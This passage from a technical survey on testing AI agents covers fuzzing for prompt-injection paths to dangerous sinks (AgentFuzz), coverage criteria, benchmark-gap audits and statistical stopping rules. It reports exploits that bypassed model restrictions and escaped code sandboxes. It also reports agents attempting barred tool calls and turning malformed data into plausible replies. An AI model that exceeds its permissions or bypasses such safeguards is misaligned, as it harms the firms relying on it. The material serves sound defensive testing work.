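| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 |
| Best general-purpose baseline | 2 | 0 |

HarnessTester was compared with one existing tool on the Python systems and another on the TypeScript systems. Much of its advantage came from contract support, without which the count fell by almost two thirds. One rejected test omitted a required field and checked that the harness handled the omission in a way nobody had promised.

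HarnessTester missed 207 of the 250 bugs, or 83%, even when pointed at the code that contained them. These bugs were probably harder to find than average, because the existing tests had missed them too. A clean result from HarnessTester is therefore weak evidence that a function has no bugs.

Xiong and colleagues then applied it to current versions of the systems, choosing 100 functions from each of 11 codebases. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepted reports. Developers had confirmed 69 of the other 77, or 90%. Generating the tests cost about $82 in total.

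That cost doesn't include the time people spent inspecting every failed test. For the historical bugs, the fixed version helped filter out false alarms, but a tester working on current code has no fixed version. The 122 bugs remained after inspection, so they don't indicate how many false alarms a tester should expect.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It masks passwords before saving a record of its actions. HarnessTester placed a dummy secret in a list inside another list. The masking code skipped the inner list, so the secret remained readable in the saved file. Nothing crashed, but the test detected the leak because it opened the file and searched for the secret.

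### AgentFuzz and the real model

HarnessTester shows what the harness does with a given output, but it doesn't test whether a model can be led to write it. AgentFuzz keeps the real model in the loop and searches for user requests that make it pass a test value to a sink. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), describe the procedure:

1. AgentFuzz finds the calls to known sinks in the source code and traces each one back through the functions that lead to it.
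2. A language model reads the names of the classes and methods on that path and writes a request that should trigger them. A method called `calculate_invoice_total`, for instance, suggests asking for the total of an invoice.
3. The agent runs the request, and AgentFuzz records which methods ran and scores the result.
4. AgentFuzz picks a high-scoring request and changes it. One mutator rewords it so that the model chooses the right component. The other works out which argument value would pass the next check in the code and puts that value into the request.
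5. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and monitors whether it arrives there.

The score has much the same parts as TrustProbe's but weights them differently:

F = 0.5m + 0.5/x − 0.2s − 0.1c.

Here m is a model's rating from 0 to 10 of how closely the methods that ran match the intended ones, x is the distance in the code to the sink, and s and c are the number of times AgentFuzz has already selected the request and the path, respectively.

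With these weights, meaning can add up to 5 points, while distance adds at most 0.5 for any request at least one step from the sink. Distance is also often unavailable because many agents look up the next function only while running.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, all using GPT-4o. AgentFuzz examined 828 calls to sinks, with five minutes for each, and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents. The paper's results table lists 23 CVE identifiers, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, although one passage gives 27. They then switched off parts of the method one at a time:

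| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Requests chosen by distance, without the rating of meaning | 27 |
| Requests chosen at random | 26 |
| Initial requests only, without mutation | 25 |
| Generic initial requests | 19 |

Choosing by distance alone found only one more vulnerability than choosing at random, so nearly all the gain from feedback came from the rating of meaning. Replacing the initial requests with generic ones caused the largest loss, which agrees with the results for AgentVigil and TrustProbe.

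### What 100% precision means

All 34 vulnerabilities that AgentFuzz reported were real. This is plausible because its oracle reports a vulnerability only after the test value has reached the sink in an actual run. LLMSmith, an earlier method that relies on reading the code, reported 342 paths in the same agents, of which only 10 were real vulnerabilities. Developers can therefore start fixing what AgentFuzz reports with little checking, though 34 correct reports are statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

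Precision does not measure how many vulnerabilities AgentFuzz missed. Liu and colleagues report a recall of 97%, but they calculated it from a list of 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz had found itself. A more informative test was their manual check of 83 randomly chosen sink calls that AgentFuzz had reported as clean, one of which was vulnerable. At that rate, about 10 of the roughly 794 calls reported as clean would be vulnerable, which would put recall nearer 78%. This estimate rests on a single case, and the true number of missed vulnerabilities could be as high as about 50.

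In the missed case, the agent stored the hostile text and passed it to the sink only during a second request. AgentFuzz looks for vulnerabilities that a single request can trigger, so it could also miss a route through the office assistant's notes. ChainFuzzer's shared-store rule addresses some routes of this kind. A tester would also have to add send_mail to AgentFuzz's list of sinks, as with ChainFuzzer.

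The attacker in these tests was a user who typed requests directly to the agent, so 100% precision does not mean that a stranger could exploit every vulnerability by email. Liu and colleagues exploited all 34 by hand, but 14 required getting around the model's restrictions and 5 required escaping a restricted environment for running code. A newer model might refuse more of these requests even if the unsafe code behind it stayed the same.

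Developers can often fix the code that reads the model's output without changing the model. In Chen and colleagues' sample, developers had merged a harness fix for 22 of the 62 reports about unexpected arguments, commonly by checking the arguments before running the tool. For run_script, the harness could accept only scripts from an approved list and pass file names separately from the command. The tester can then rerun the same mocked outputs to check the fix.

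## Measuring how much has been tested

A tester can conclude little from two thousand clean runs without knowing what they exercised. Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that the tests have exercised, so it depends on which items the tester lists and what counts as exercising one. In conventional code, the tester can take the list of lines and branches from the source code, but for an agent, somebody has to decide what belongs on the list.

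In a hypothetical set of tests of the office assistant, the main agent used every built-in tool except write_note and run_script, and the sub-agent used only fetch_page. The tester also tried once to get the sub-agent to call a tool it isn't allowed to use.

### Channel coverage

Channel coverage is the share of input channels in the inventory through which test text reached a model's context. A hostile test email doesn't count if the assistant never opened it.

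Suppose the tester typed unusual requests into the chat and planted text in mail, calendar entries, the firm's files and web pages. Suppose also that the log shows the sub-agent repeating some of the planted web text in its answer to the main agent. Six of the 17 channels have carried test text, so channel coverage is 35%. Coverage of 100% would mean that every listed channel had carried at least one test text.

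Channel coverage counts a channel as tested after a single input, even a harmless sentence in a calendar entry, so tests with full coverage could still miss almost any failure. It also ignores what the tester wanted the text to make the assistant do. The assistant has 17 channels and five sinks, and text from every channel can reach every sink directly or indirectly, which makes 85 channel-sink pairs. If the tester aimed the text in each of the six tested channels at a single sink, the tests covered 6 of those 85 pairs, or 7%.

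An incomplete inventory inflates the coverage figure. A tester who worked only from the list of tools would have found eight channels, four of which carried test text, and would report 50% coverage for the same tests. A recall estimate can partly correct for this. If a colleague added ten harmless channels to a test copy and the tester found eight of them, the real number of channels is probably nearer 21 than 17, and coverage nearer 28% than 35%. Ten additions give only a rough estimate, and the colleague may not have thought of the kinds of channel that are hardest to find.

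### Agents, tools and delegation

The simplest measure for tools is tool coverage, the share of the available tools that at least one run used. The office assistant's tests used six of its eight built-in tools, or 75%. (The travel server is left out here to keep the numbers small.)

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, also consider which agent used each tool. They draw the system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. An allowed edge connects an agent to a tool it may call, a restricted edge to a tool it may not call, and a delegation edge to another agent it can pass work to. Each kind of edge has its own coverage criterion, and a fourth criterion covers the agents that work can reach from the agent that receives the user's request.

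For each criterion, coverage is

|{o ∈ O : some test shows o}| / |O|,

where O is the set of items to cover. If O is empty, coverage is 1, so a system without any restrictions scores 100% for testing its restrictions.

| Criterion | Items in the office assistant | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | The main agent and the sub-agent | 2/2 (100%) |
| Allowed tool edges | 8 for the main agent, 3 for the sub-agent | 7/11 (64%) |
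| Restricted tool edges | 5 for the sub-agent | 1/5 (20%) |
| Delegation edges | From the main agent to the sub-agent | 1/1 (100%) |

Tool coverage of 75% still leaves important gaps. The two unused tools are write_note, which can carry a stranger's text into later sessions, and run_script, the assistant's most obvious sink. The figure also counts search_files as tested because the main agent used it. The sub-agent never did, although it could leak a private file by combining search_files with fetch_page.

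Allowed-edge coverage shows that gap. The four missing edges are the main agent's use of write_note and run_script, and the sub-agent's use of search_files and write_note. But even 11/11 wouldn't prove that any test had tried the leak. Eleven separate runs with one tool call each would cover every allowed edge, but the sub-agent would never read a file and then request a web address in the same run. The edges also leave out tool arguments, and no edge covers the route by which notes return to the main agent.

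The 1/5 for restricted edges needs the most care. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restricted edge as covered only if the run left explicit evidence, such as a rejection by the harness, a recorded refusal or a recorded attempt to call the tool. Suppose the tester planted a request for the sub-agent to send an email, and the sub-agent just answered the original question. The trace would show no call to send_mail, but it also wouldn't show that the run had tested the restriction, so coverage would be 0/5.

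A well-built harness may never offer send_mail to the sub-agent, so the model would have little reason to request it. In that case, the tester can replace the sub-agent's model with a mock that requests each of the five barred tools. Five such runs would bring restricted-edge coverage to 5/5 and show whether the harness blocks the calls, but not how often the real model attempts them.

### Structural coverage of ten workflows

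Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied their criteria to ten systems built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for writing agents. The systems had 49 reachable agents and 403 items to cover. For each tool or delegation edge, a language model wrote a user request that should trigger it without naming the tool or agent. If the trace didn't show the intended event, the model revised the request, up to five attempts. GPT-4.1 mini both wrote the requests and ran the agents, and stubs replaced the tools.

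According to the paper's results tables, the tests covered 45 of 65 allowed edges (69%) and 31 of 41 delegation edges (76%). The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the totals in the tables add up to the paper's 403 items.

The tests were more likely to miss tools farther from the first agent. In the four simplest systems, where no tool was more than one delegation away, the tests covered all seven allowed edges. In the other systems, they often missed tools that were two delegations away or whose agent had much the same job as another.

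Some items may have been impossible to cover. One investment system accounted for 11 of the 20 missed allowed edges, and many of its listed "tools" were handoffs to other agents, which the test software couldn't call as tools. A tester who finds such items should take them off the list and give the reason, since leaving them in makes the tests look less thorough than they were. Items that are only hard to reach should stay on the list, because removing them would hide real gaps in the testing.

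A covered edge may also be rarely used in practice. In one system, the tester's model needed four attempts to make an assistant hand a conversation to its Spanish-speaking colleague. The assistant answered the first three requests itself, twice in Spanish, and delegated only when the fourth explicitly allowed for a connection to someone who could help in Spanish. The edge then counted as covered, although three fairly natural requests had not triggered it.

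The experiment probed all 248 restricted edges but counted an edge only if the agent attempted the barred call. Agents did so on 23 edges (9.3%), across six of the ten systems. By this measure, an agent that always keeps to its permissions scores 0%, and one that tries every barred tool scores 100%. A tester should therefore report how many restrictions the tests probed and, separately, how many the agent tried to break.

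Even the 23 leaves out some attempts. A customer-service system scored zero out of four, but one probe aimed at its seat-booking agent led a different agent to try a tool it was barred from using. The attempt didn't count because the probe had missed its target. It is still a finding for the system's owner, so the tester should search every trace for barred calls, whatever the test was for.

Adding the four criteria together would be misleading, because the combined score would mainly reflect how the tester had counted restrictions. In all ten systems, the allowed and restricted edges together cover every possible pairing of agent and tool, so the number of restricted edges grows quickly with the size of the system. Restricted edges account for 62% of the 403 items, and for 132 of the 167 items in the largest system.

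Full structural coverage would mean that every agent had run, every allowed call and delegation had happened, and every restriction had produced some evidence, but the answers could still be wrong. In a further test of the customer-service system, the stubs returned malformed data, and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. The run passed because the check only required the agent to call the tool, finish without crashing and keep the raw error out of its reply.

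These percentages all come from single runs of an older model, mostly on small demonstration systems, so they are weak evidence about a current product. The definitions don't depend on the model, so a tester can reuse them.

### AgentAssay's five-part measure

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds items that the graph leaves out. AgentAssay is a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse after a change, and it measures coverage in five parts:

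| Part | Definition | What a full score would mean | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | Some run used every tool | Which agent used it, and with what arguments |
| Paths | Distinct paths seen / estimated number of paths | The runs have taken as many paths as the estimate predicts | Arguments, and paths too rare to affect the estimate |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), for n distinct states | The formula never reaches 100% | States that the tester's categories merge |
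| Boundaries | Parameter limits tested / limits listed | Some call used a value at or near every limit | Values in between, and combinations of values |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | The tests ran on every intended model | A provider's later changes to a model |

A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in one run, much like the sequences that VeriGrey uses to guide its search. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so AgentAssay estimates the number with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If d is the number of distinct paths seen so far, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is

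d + f₁²/(2f₂).

If many paths have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. Suppose 40 runs of the office assistant took 12 distinct paths, six of them once and three of them twice. The estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, and path coverage is 12/18, or 67%.

Suppose the tester now makes one more run. If it takes a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 49/6, or about 21.2, and coverage falls to 61% even though the tester has discovered something. If the run repeats a path that had occurred only once, the estimate falls to about 15.1 and coverage rises to 79%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall temporarily and argues that the effect fades with more runs. In small tests, it is better to report the three counts alongside the percentage. The formula also fails if no path has occurred exactly twice, because it then divides by zero.

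State coverage depends on λ, which the tester sets to the number of distinct states expected for this kind of agent. A state combines the agent's position in its workflow, its stored variables and its recent conversation. Because the possible conversations are endless, the tester sorts states into a limited set of categories. If the runs reach 30 states, coverage is 78% when λ is 20 but 39% when λ is 60. Reaching exactly λ states gives only 63%.

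To cover boundaries, a tester of the office assistant would list limits such as create_event's 5-minute minimum and 480-minute maximum. AgentAssay accepts a value within some tolerance of a limit, so a 475-minute meeting might count as a test of the maximum, even though it wouldn't reveal a harness that wrongly rejects 480. It is safer to count the lower and upper limits as separate items and to require the exact values.

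The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, which means multiplying them and taking the fifth root. A zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Suppose the office assistant scores 75% for tools, 67% for paths, 78% for states, 40% for boundaries and 100% for models, since the firm uses only one. The overall score is

(0.75 × 0.67 × 0.78 × 0.40 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 69%.

If the firm decides to support a second model and hasn't tested it yet, the score drops to 60%. Raising λ from 20 to 60 also lowers the original score to 60%. Neither change involves running or deleting a test, so overall scores are comparable only when they are based on the same lists and settings. The five separate figures are more useful because here they point the tester to the boundaries.

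Bhardwaj also argues that if one set of tests scores at least as well as another on all five parts, it should find at least as many faults on average, given some conditions on how faults are distributed. This argument doesn't apply when one set covers more tools and the other covers more boundaries. It also doesn't show how many faults remain at 69%.

### Skill coverage

Tool and path coverage don't show whether a run tested the instructions in an installed skill. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) turns each testable instruction into a statement of the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)". It leaves out background and details such as the skill author's name. A language model proposes the statements, and people then correct, split or discard them.

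Suppose the office assistant's quotation skill requires the agent to ask for the user's approval before sending a quotation over €10,000. A run with a €20,000 quotation covers this rule whether the agent asks for approval and passes or sends the quotation without asking and fails, because coverage measures whether the condition arose. A run with a €500 quotation doesn't cover the rule.

For a set J of judgements, each of which pairs one rule with one run, skill coverage is

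(number labelled pass or fail) / |J|.

Full skill coverage would mean that every rule's condition had arisen in every run paired with that rule. A separate figure measures whether the agent obeyed the rules. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the rules are good. A malicious skill might contain a rule to send the price list to a stranger, and an agent that passed the test for that rule would harm the firm. Coverage also leaves out anything the skill's author forgot to mention.

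Tan and colleagues applied the measure to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with 202 attached skills. They extracted 4,283 distinct rules. Five agent-model combinations ran every task three times, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the traces. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51%.

Completing more tasks didn't go with higher coverage across the five combinations. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 53.26% of the tasks and covered 43.60% of the rules. The agent OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed only 32.95% of the tasks, but covered 43.73%. Within each combination, successful runs did cover more than failed ones, by about 10 percentage points on average. (The coverage ranges given for successful and failed runs must use a different denominator from the overall figures, because Claude Code's overall 38.66% is below both.)

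The formula averages over pairs of rule and run, so it doesn't show how many rules at least one test covered. If one task exercises half the rules in the quotation skill and another task exercises the other half, the formula gives 50%, although the two tasks together exercise every rule. SkillsBench attaches some skills to several tasks, and the agents ran each task three times, so the share of rules covered at least once was probably higher than 45%. A tester deciding which tests to write next needs that share and, above all, the list of rules that no run has covered.

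The judge's verdicts on whether a run covered a rule matched people's on 318 of 359 sampled pairs (88.58%), while two people agreed with each other on 352. If all 41 disagreements went in the same direction, the judge's coverage figure for the sample would be off by 11 percentage points. The five combinations differ by less than 7 points, so their ranking isn't reliable.

Even in successful runs, agents obeyed only 73.3% of the rules that the runs covered. Tan and colleagues rewrote skills to emphasize the rules that agents had broken in failed tasks, without adding new advice, and reran those tasks. On average, 16.0% of the reruns succeeded. They didn't compare these with reruns using the original skills, some of which would probably have succeeded too, since agents vary from run to run. The list of broken rules is still useful because it separates rules that the agent ignores from situations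 that the skill doesn't cover.

### SafeAudit and the gaps in benchmarks

A firm may rely on a published safety benchmark instead of writing its own tests. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) present SafeAudit, which estimates what such a benchmark leaves out. They assume an ordinary user whose request may be vague, so their results concern accidents more than attacks.

SafeAudit first uses a language model to generate new test cases. The model receives the list of tools, proposes sequences of calls that a real task might need, and works out how each sequence could go wrong. For example, the agent might pick one of several matching search results without asking, or skip the check that an action worked. The model then writes concrete cases that vary the user and how much freedom the agent has.

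The next step is to work out what the benchmark already covers:

1. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a short safety rule that prevents the unsafe behaviour. For the office assistant, a rule might say that the agent must ask which person the user means if several contacts share a first name.
2. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together fix the benchmark's unsafe cases, and a person removes duplicates.
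3. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's standing instructions one at a time. After each addition, it reruns the new cases that are still unsafe and drops any that a judge model now labels safe.
4. The cases left at the end count as uncovered. The uncovered rate is their number divided by the number of generated cases.

In one remaining case, the user asked the agent to use the payment link in a particular email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one.

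Chen and colleagues examined three benchmarks with four environments each, using 500 generated cases per environment and three models as the agent. That gives 12 uncovered rates for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Lowest | Highest | Average | Rates above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11.0% | 69.6% | 46% | 10 of 12 |
| AgentHarm | 6.4% | 19.6% | 13% | 0 of 12 |
| ToolSafety | 5.6% | 78.0% | 35% | 9 of 12 |

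The abstract reports that SafeAudit uncovers more than 20% of unsafe behaviour that the benchmarks miss. This holds on average, with a mean of 31% across all 36 rates, but 17 of the rates are below 20%, including every one for AgentHarm.

The uncovered rate is a share of all generated cases, including those that were never unsafe, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the benchmark covers 80% of the ways to fail. Suppose 200 of 500 cases were safe from the start, the rules fixed 150 and the other 150 stayed unsafe. The uncovered rate would be 30%, although the rules had failed on half of the unsafe cases. A rate of zero would mean only that the agent handled every generated case safely, either on its own or because of the rules.

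Chen and colleagues generated more cases and found that the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as progress towards broader coverage. But the rate is a proportion, and most proportions level off as the sample grows. A tester would have to count distinct kinds of failure to judge whether new ones are running out.

### Whether surviving the rules makes a case new

SafeAudit treats a case as new if the benchmark's rules don't prevent it. This avoids having to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. It works only if the agent follows the rules and the judge labels the runs correctly.

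Agents differ widely in how well they follow rules. On the same five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, the uncovered rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for the smaller model Qwen3-32B. In the email environment, the rates were 9.8% and 45.0%. Most of the cases that survived with Qwen3-32B therefore can't be called new just because they survived. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate partly to its ability to apply the rules to unfamiliar cases.

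The measured rates also depend on which model is the judge. SafeAudit usually uses a small model with a reported accuracy of 91.5%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for the email environment and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for a banking environment. With either judge, SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than a simpler generator, so its advantage seems real even though the exact rates are uncertain.

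Random variation can instead make coverage look higher than it is, because a case leaves the pool permanently as soon as one run looks safe. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 80% of runs of a case, whatever rules it has. With ten rules, the case stays in the pool only if all ten runs look unsafe, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, if the runs are independent. The other 89% of such cases would count as covered although no rule had any effect. A benchmark that yields more rules would then look more complete because each case gets more chances to drop out.

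In a second test, Chen and colleagues checked whether the remaining unsafe cases were new. They had GPT-5-mini label each one by what went wrong, where in the task it happened and the kind of situation. A case counted as new if nothing in the benchmark matched it on all three. In most environments, more than half of the remaining cases were new, but a substantial minority repeated something already in the benchmark. In their introduction, they put novel patterns at about 11%, roughly half the headline figure for uncovered behaviour. This test also relies on a model's judgement, and it counts an old mistake as new even if only the situation is different.

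The uncovered rate is therefore best read as the share of generated cases that a particular agent still gets wrong with the benchmark's rules in its instructions. That is useful to a firm, but it isn't a measure of novelty. A tester who wants to measure novelty could add three controls:

- Reword some of the benchmark's own cases and run them under the rules. Any that stay unsafe show how often a familiar case survives.
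- Replace the rules with the same number of irrelevant ones. Cases that drop out anyway did so by chance or because of the longer instructions.
- Write a new rule for each surviving case and rerun it several times. If the agent still behaves unsafely, the problem may be that it doesn't follow rules, and a missing rule can't explain the failure.

### Neuron coverage

Some researchers look for items to count inside the model. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which produces a number for a given input. For a network f, a set of test inputs D and a set of units U, neuron coverage is

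coverage(f, D) = (1/|U|) Σ φ(u, D),

where the sum runs over all units u in U. In the classic version, φ(u, D) is 1 if the unit's output reaches a chosen threshold for at least one input in D, and 0 otherwise. Full coverage would mean that every neuron had reached the threshold at least once.

Neuron coverage adapts code coverage to neural networks, on the assumption that a fault may sit in a part of the network that no test has activated. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the testing tool DeepXplore in 2017. Later versions divide each neuron's output range into intervals, check for outputs outside the range seen in training, or measure how neurons vary together. Most of this work concerned image recognition, and critics found that some versions had little connection with model quality.

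Ren and colleagues tested seven such criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used models including BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are much smaller and older than the models in today's agents. The inputs were texts for tasks such as classifying news stories.

The main experiment separates the effect of errors from the effect of novelty. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then changed characters or words to make two sets, one that the model got wrong and one that it still got right. If coverage helps find errors, adding the first set should raise coverage clearly more than adding the second.

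Inputs that caused errors raised coverage only slightly more than harmless changes did. The abstract gives the extra coverage as 0.32%, and the results section gives it as 0.28%. The entries in the results table average a gain of about 4.6 percentage points from harmless changes and 4.8 from changes that caused errors, so nearly all the gain came from the inputs being new. The extra effect was statistically significant in 16 of 33 combinations of criterion setting and type of model, so it probably exists, but it is far too small to guide a tester.

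The threshold has a much larger effect. With the original inputs, neuron coverage of Llama 2 was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.50 and 37.1% at 0.75. BERT reached 100% at the lowest threshold before the testers added any difficult inputs. The score on one criterion, based on how neurons vary together, fell when the testers added more inputs.

Neuron coverage worked better as a measure of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it tracked how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 it tracked how evenly they were divided among categories. Using it to guide input generation produced slightly more inputs that fooled the model. The paper gives this gain as 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction, and neither would justify much extra computation.

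The case for neuron coverage is even weaker for agents. A tester can't record the neuron activations of a hosted model, and the study's inputs were misspelled or reworded texts, with no tools or planted instructions. A tester who runs an open model could use neuron coverage as a rough check on how varied the inputs are, though comparing the texts themselves takes less compute.

### No agreed standard

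Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe structural measures of test adequacy for multi-agent systems as "comparatively underdeveloped", and Tan and colleagues present theirs as a first step. Each of the 2026 papers on agents defines its own items to count, so testers have no common rule that, for example, 80% is enough. A contract requirement of "80% coverage" means very little unless it also names the items.

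For the office assistant, the same tests cover 20% of restricted edges, 35% of channels, 64% of allowed edges, 75% of tools and 100% of agents. A supplier could accurately quote any of these figures. Line and branch coverage of the harness has a settled definition, but it would only add a figure for a different part of the system.

A percentage is worth reporting only alongside the dated list it was calculated from, the evidence that counted as exercising an item, the number of runs per item, and any items the tester removed as impossible. Someone judging the test should also ask which items no run exercised. For the office assistant, that list would include "no test called run_script" and "no test text reached the saved notes", and the firm could act on either without knowing the percentage.

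## Deciding when to stop and when to test again

No campaign can test every input to a channel such as email. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁵⁰ possible 50-word emails. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁵⁰ would remain, and the assistant may respond to any of them differently on different runs. The tester therefore has to estimate how much new behaviour is left to find.

People often decide when to stop fuzzing by experience. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each security researcher decided when to stop.

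### Testing as species discovery

Ecologists who sample insects never catch every species, but they can use statistics on the catch to learn about the species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to fuzzing. Each run counts as one individual, and its species is whatever feature of the program's behaviour the tester chooses to record. For the office assistant, a species can be a distinct trace, meaning a sequence of tool calls with the arguments sorted into a few categories.

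Most of the information comes from the species seen only once or twice, as in AgentAssay's estimate of the number of paths.

Suppose the tester has made 500 runs, and 30 traces occurred exactly once. If the tester picks one of these runs at random, the probability that its trace doesn't occur in the other 499 is 30/500, or 6%. Because the fuzzer chose all the inputs in the same way, the picked run is equivalent to a new run made after 499 others. The 501st run therefore has about a 6% chance of showing a new trace.

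This is the Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. To derive it formally, let pᵢ be the probability that a run shows trace i. A trace occurs exactly once if one of the n runs shows it and the other n − 1 miss it, so the expected number of such traces is

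E[f₁] = n Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing by n leaves Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected probability that a run shows a trace missing from n − 1 earlier runs. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives the same identity. If that probability is 6%, the tester can expect the next new trace in about 17 runs.

The estimate is fairly rough at this sample size. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, which puts the typical error for 500 runs under 4.5 percentage points. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) holds for any distribution of traces, but its guarantee is much weaker, with a 95% margin of 23 points for 500 runs. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes more than 10,000 runs.

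The estimated chance of finding a new path is still a better guide than the time since the last discovery. Böhme ran AFL on an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which put the estimated chance at about 7 in a million, and the latest discovery was 18 minutes old. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, but the latest discovery was 31 seconds old. Someone relying on the time since the last discovery would have wrongly thought the fuzzer was speeding up.

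If no run has failed, the discovery estimate is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next run fails, because any failure would be a new species. For the office assistant, this limit is looser than the one from the failure count, since 500 independent clean runs give an upper limit of 0.6%. Both limits cover only failures the oracle can recognize. The discovery estimate is useful mainly because it shows how often the assistant still does something nobody has examined.

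Seeing a trace once also doesn't test it well, because the same tool calls can contain the right price in one run and the wrong one in the next. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that have occurred fewer than a chosen number of times.

### When the estimate is valid

The 6% applies to inputs generated the way this fuzzer generates them. If the fuzzer produces only English emails, the estimate doesn't cover Chinese calendar invitations. It also doesn't apply to ordinary use unless the test tasks occur in the same proportions as users' tasks.

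A tester who knows both sets of proportions can correct for the difference. Suppose half of the 500 runs involved web pages, but only 10% of the firm's real tasks do. Each web run gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each other run gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 25 of the 30 single traces came from web runs, the corrected estimate is (25 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8)/500, or 2.8%. The correction works only if the test tasks within each group resemble the firm's real ones.

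No such correction exists for attackers, who look for the rare input that works and don't publish the proportions of different inputs they use. *CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive program for attacking models, warns that its results don't estimate failure rates in deployment.

A fuzzer guided by feedback makes more variants of the same email after a near miss, which changes the probability of every trace. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk for such a fuzzer. A tester who trusts them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

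The existing corrections aren't accurate yet. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compared several on eight conventional programs. One used only the runs since the fuzzer last added a seed, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program, which would give testers false confidence. Another made a separate estimate for each seed and combined them. Its estimates were mostly 10 to 100 times too high, which would waste money on unneeded testing.

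Another proposal is to wait until the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, when feedback supposedly no longer matters much. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to test this idea but no results yet.

For an agent, separating searching from measuring is simpler. The tester first uses feedback to look for failures, then fixes the seeds and the mutation method, turns the feedback off and makes a fresh set of runs. The estimate comes from those runs alone. Each run should start from the same restored state.

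As with VeriGrey's feedback, the result depends on how finely the tester distinguishes traces. If any difference in the arguments counts, 450 of the 500 traces might be unique, giving an estimate of 90%, whereas perhaps three would be unique if only the set of tools counts, giving 0.6%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in text, where counting paraphrases as different items inflates the estimate. The tester should therefore decide which differences count before the campaign.

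If a species is a single tool call or transition instead of a whole trace, one run can show several new species. Lee and Böhme give an example in which the 100th run of a program enters a long, unexplored section, leaving 1,021 code elements seen only once. The standard estimate divides 1,021 by the 100 runs, which gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 do, so their estimate is 3%. In their black-box tests, a tester using the standard estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one using theirs.

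### Checking the result after every run

Testers like to check results as they come in and stop when the numbers are good. This biases the result, because an estimate that fluctuates around 6% will eventually dip below 5% by chance.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper bound on the probability that the next session shows a kind of failure not seen before. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method resembles a series of bets.

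Suppose the tester wants to show that this probability is below 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with €1. Each run without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each run with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true probability is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and at higher probabilities the gambler loses on average. The chance of the money ever reaching €20 while the probability is still 10% or more is therefore at most 1 in 20.

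The tester can check after every run and stop once the gambler has €20. With no failures, this takes 62 runs, compared with 29 if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Each new kind of failure adds about 12 runs. The full method mixes many bet sizes and starting times, because the first runs usually reveal several new failures, which would ruin a gambler who started betting immediately.

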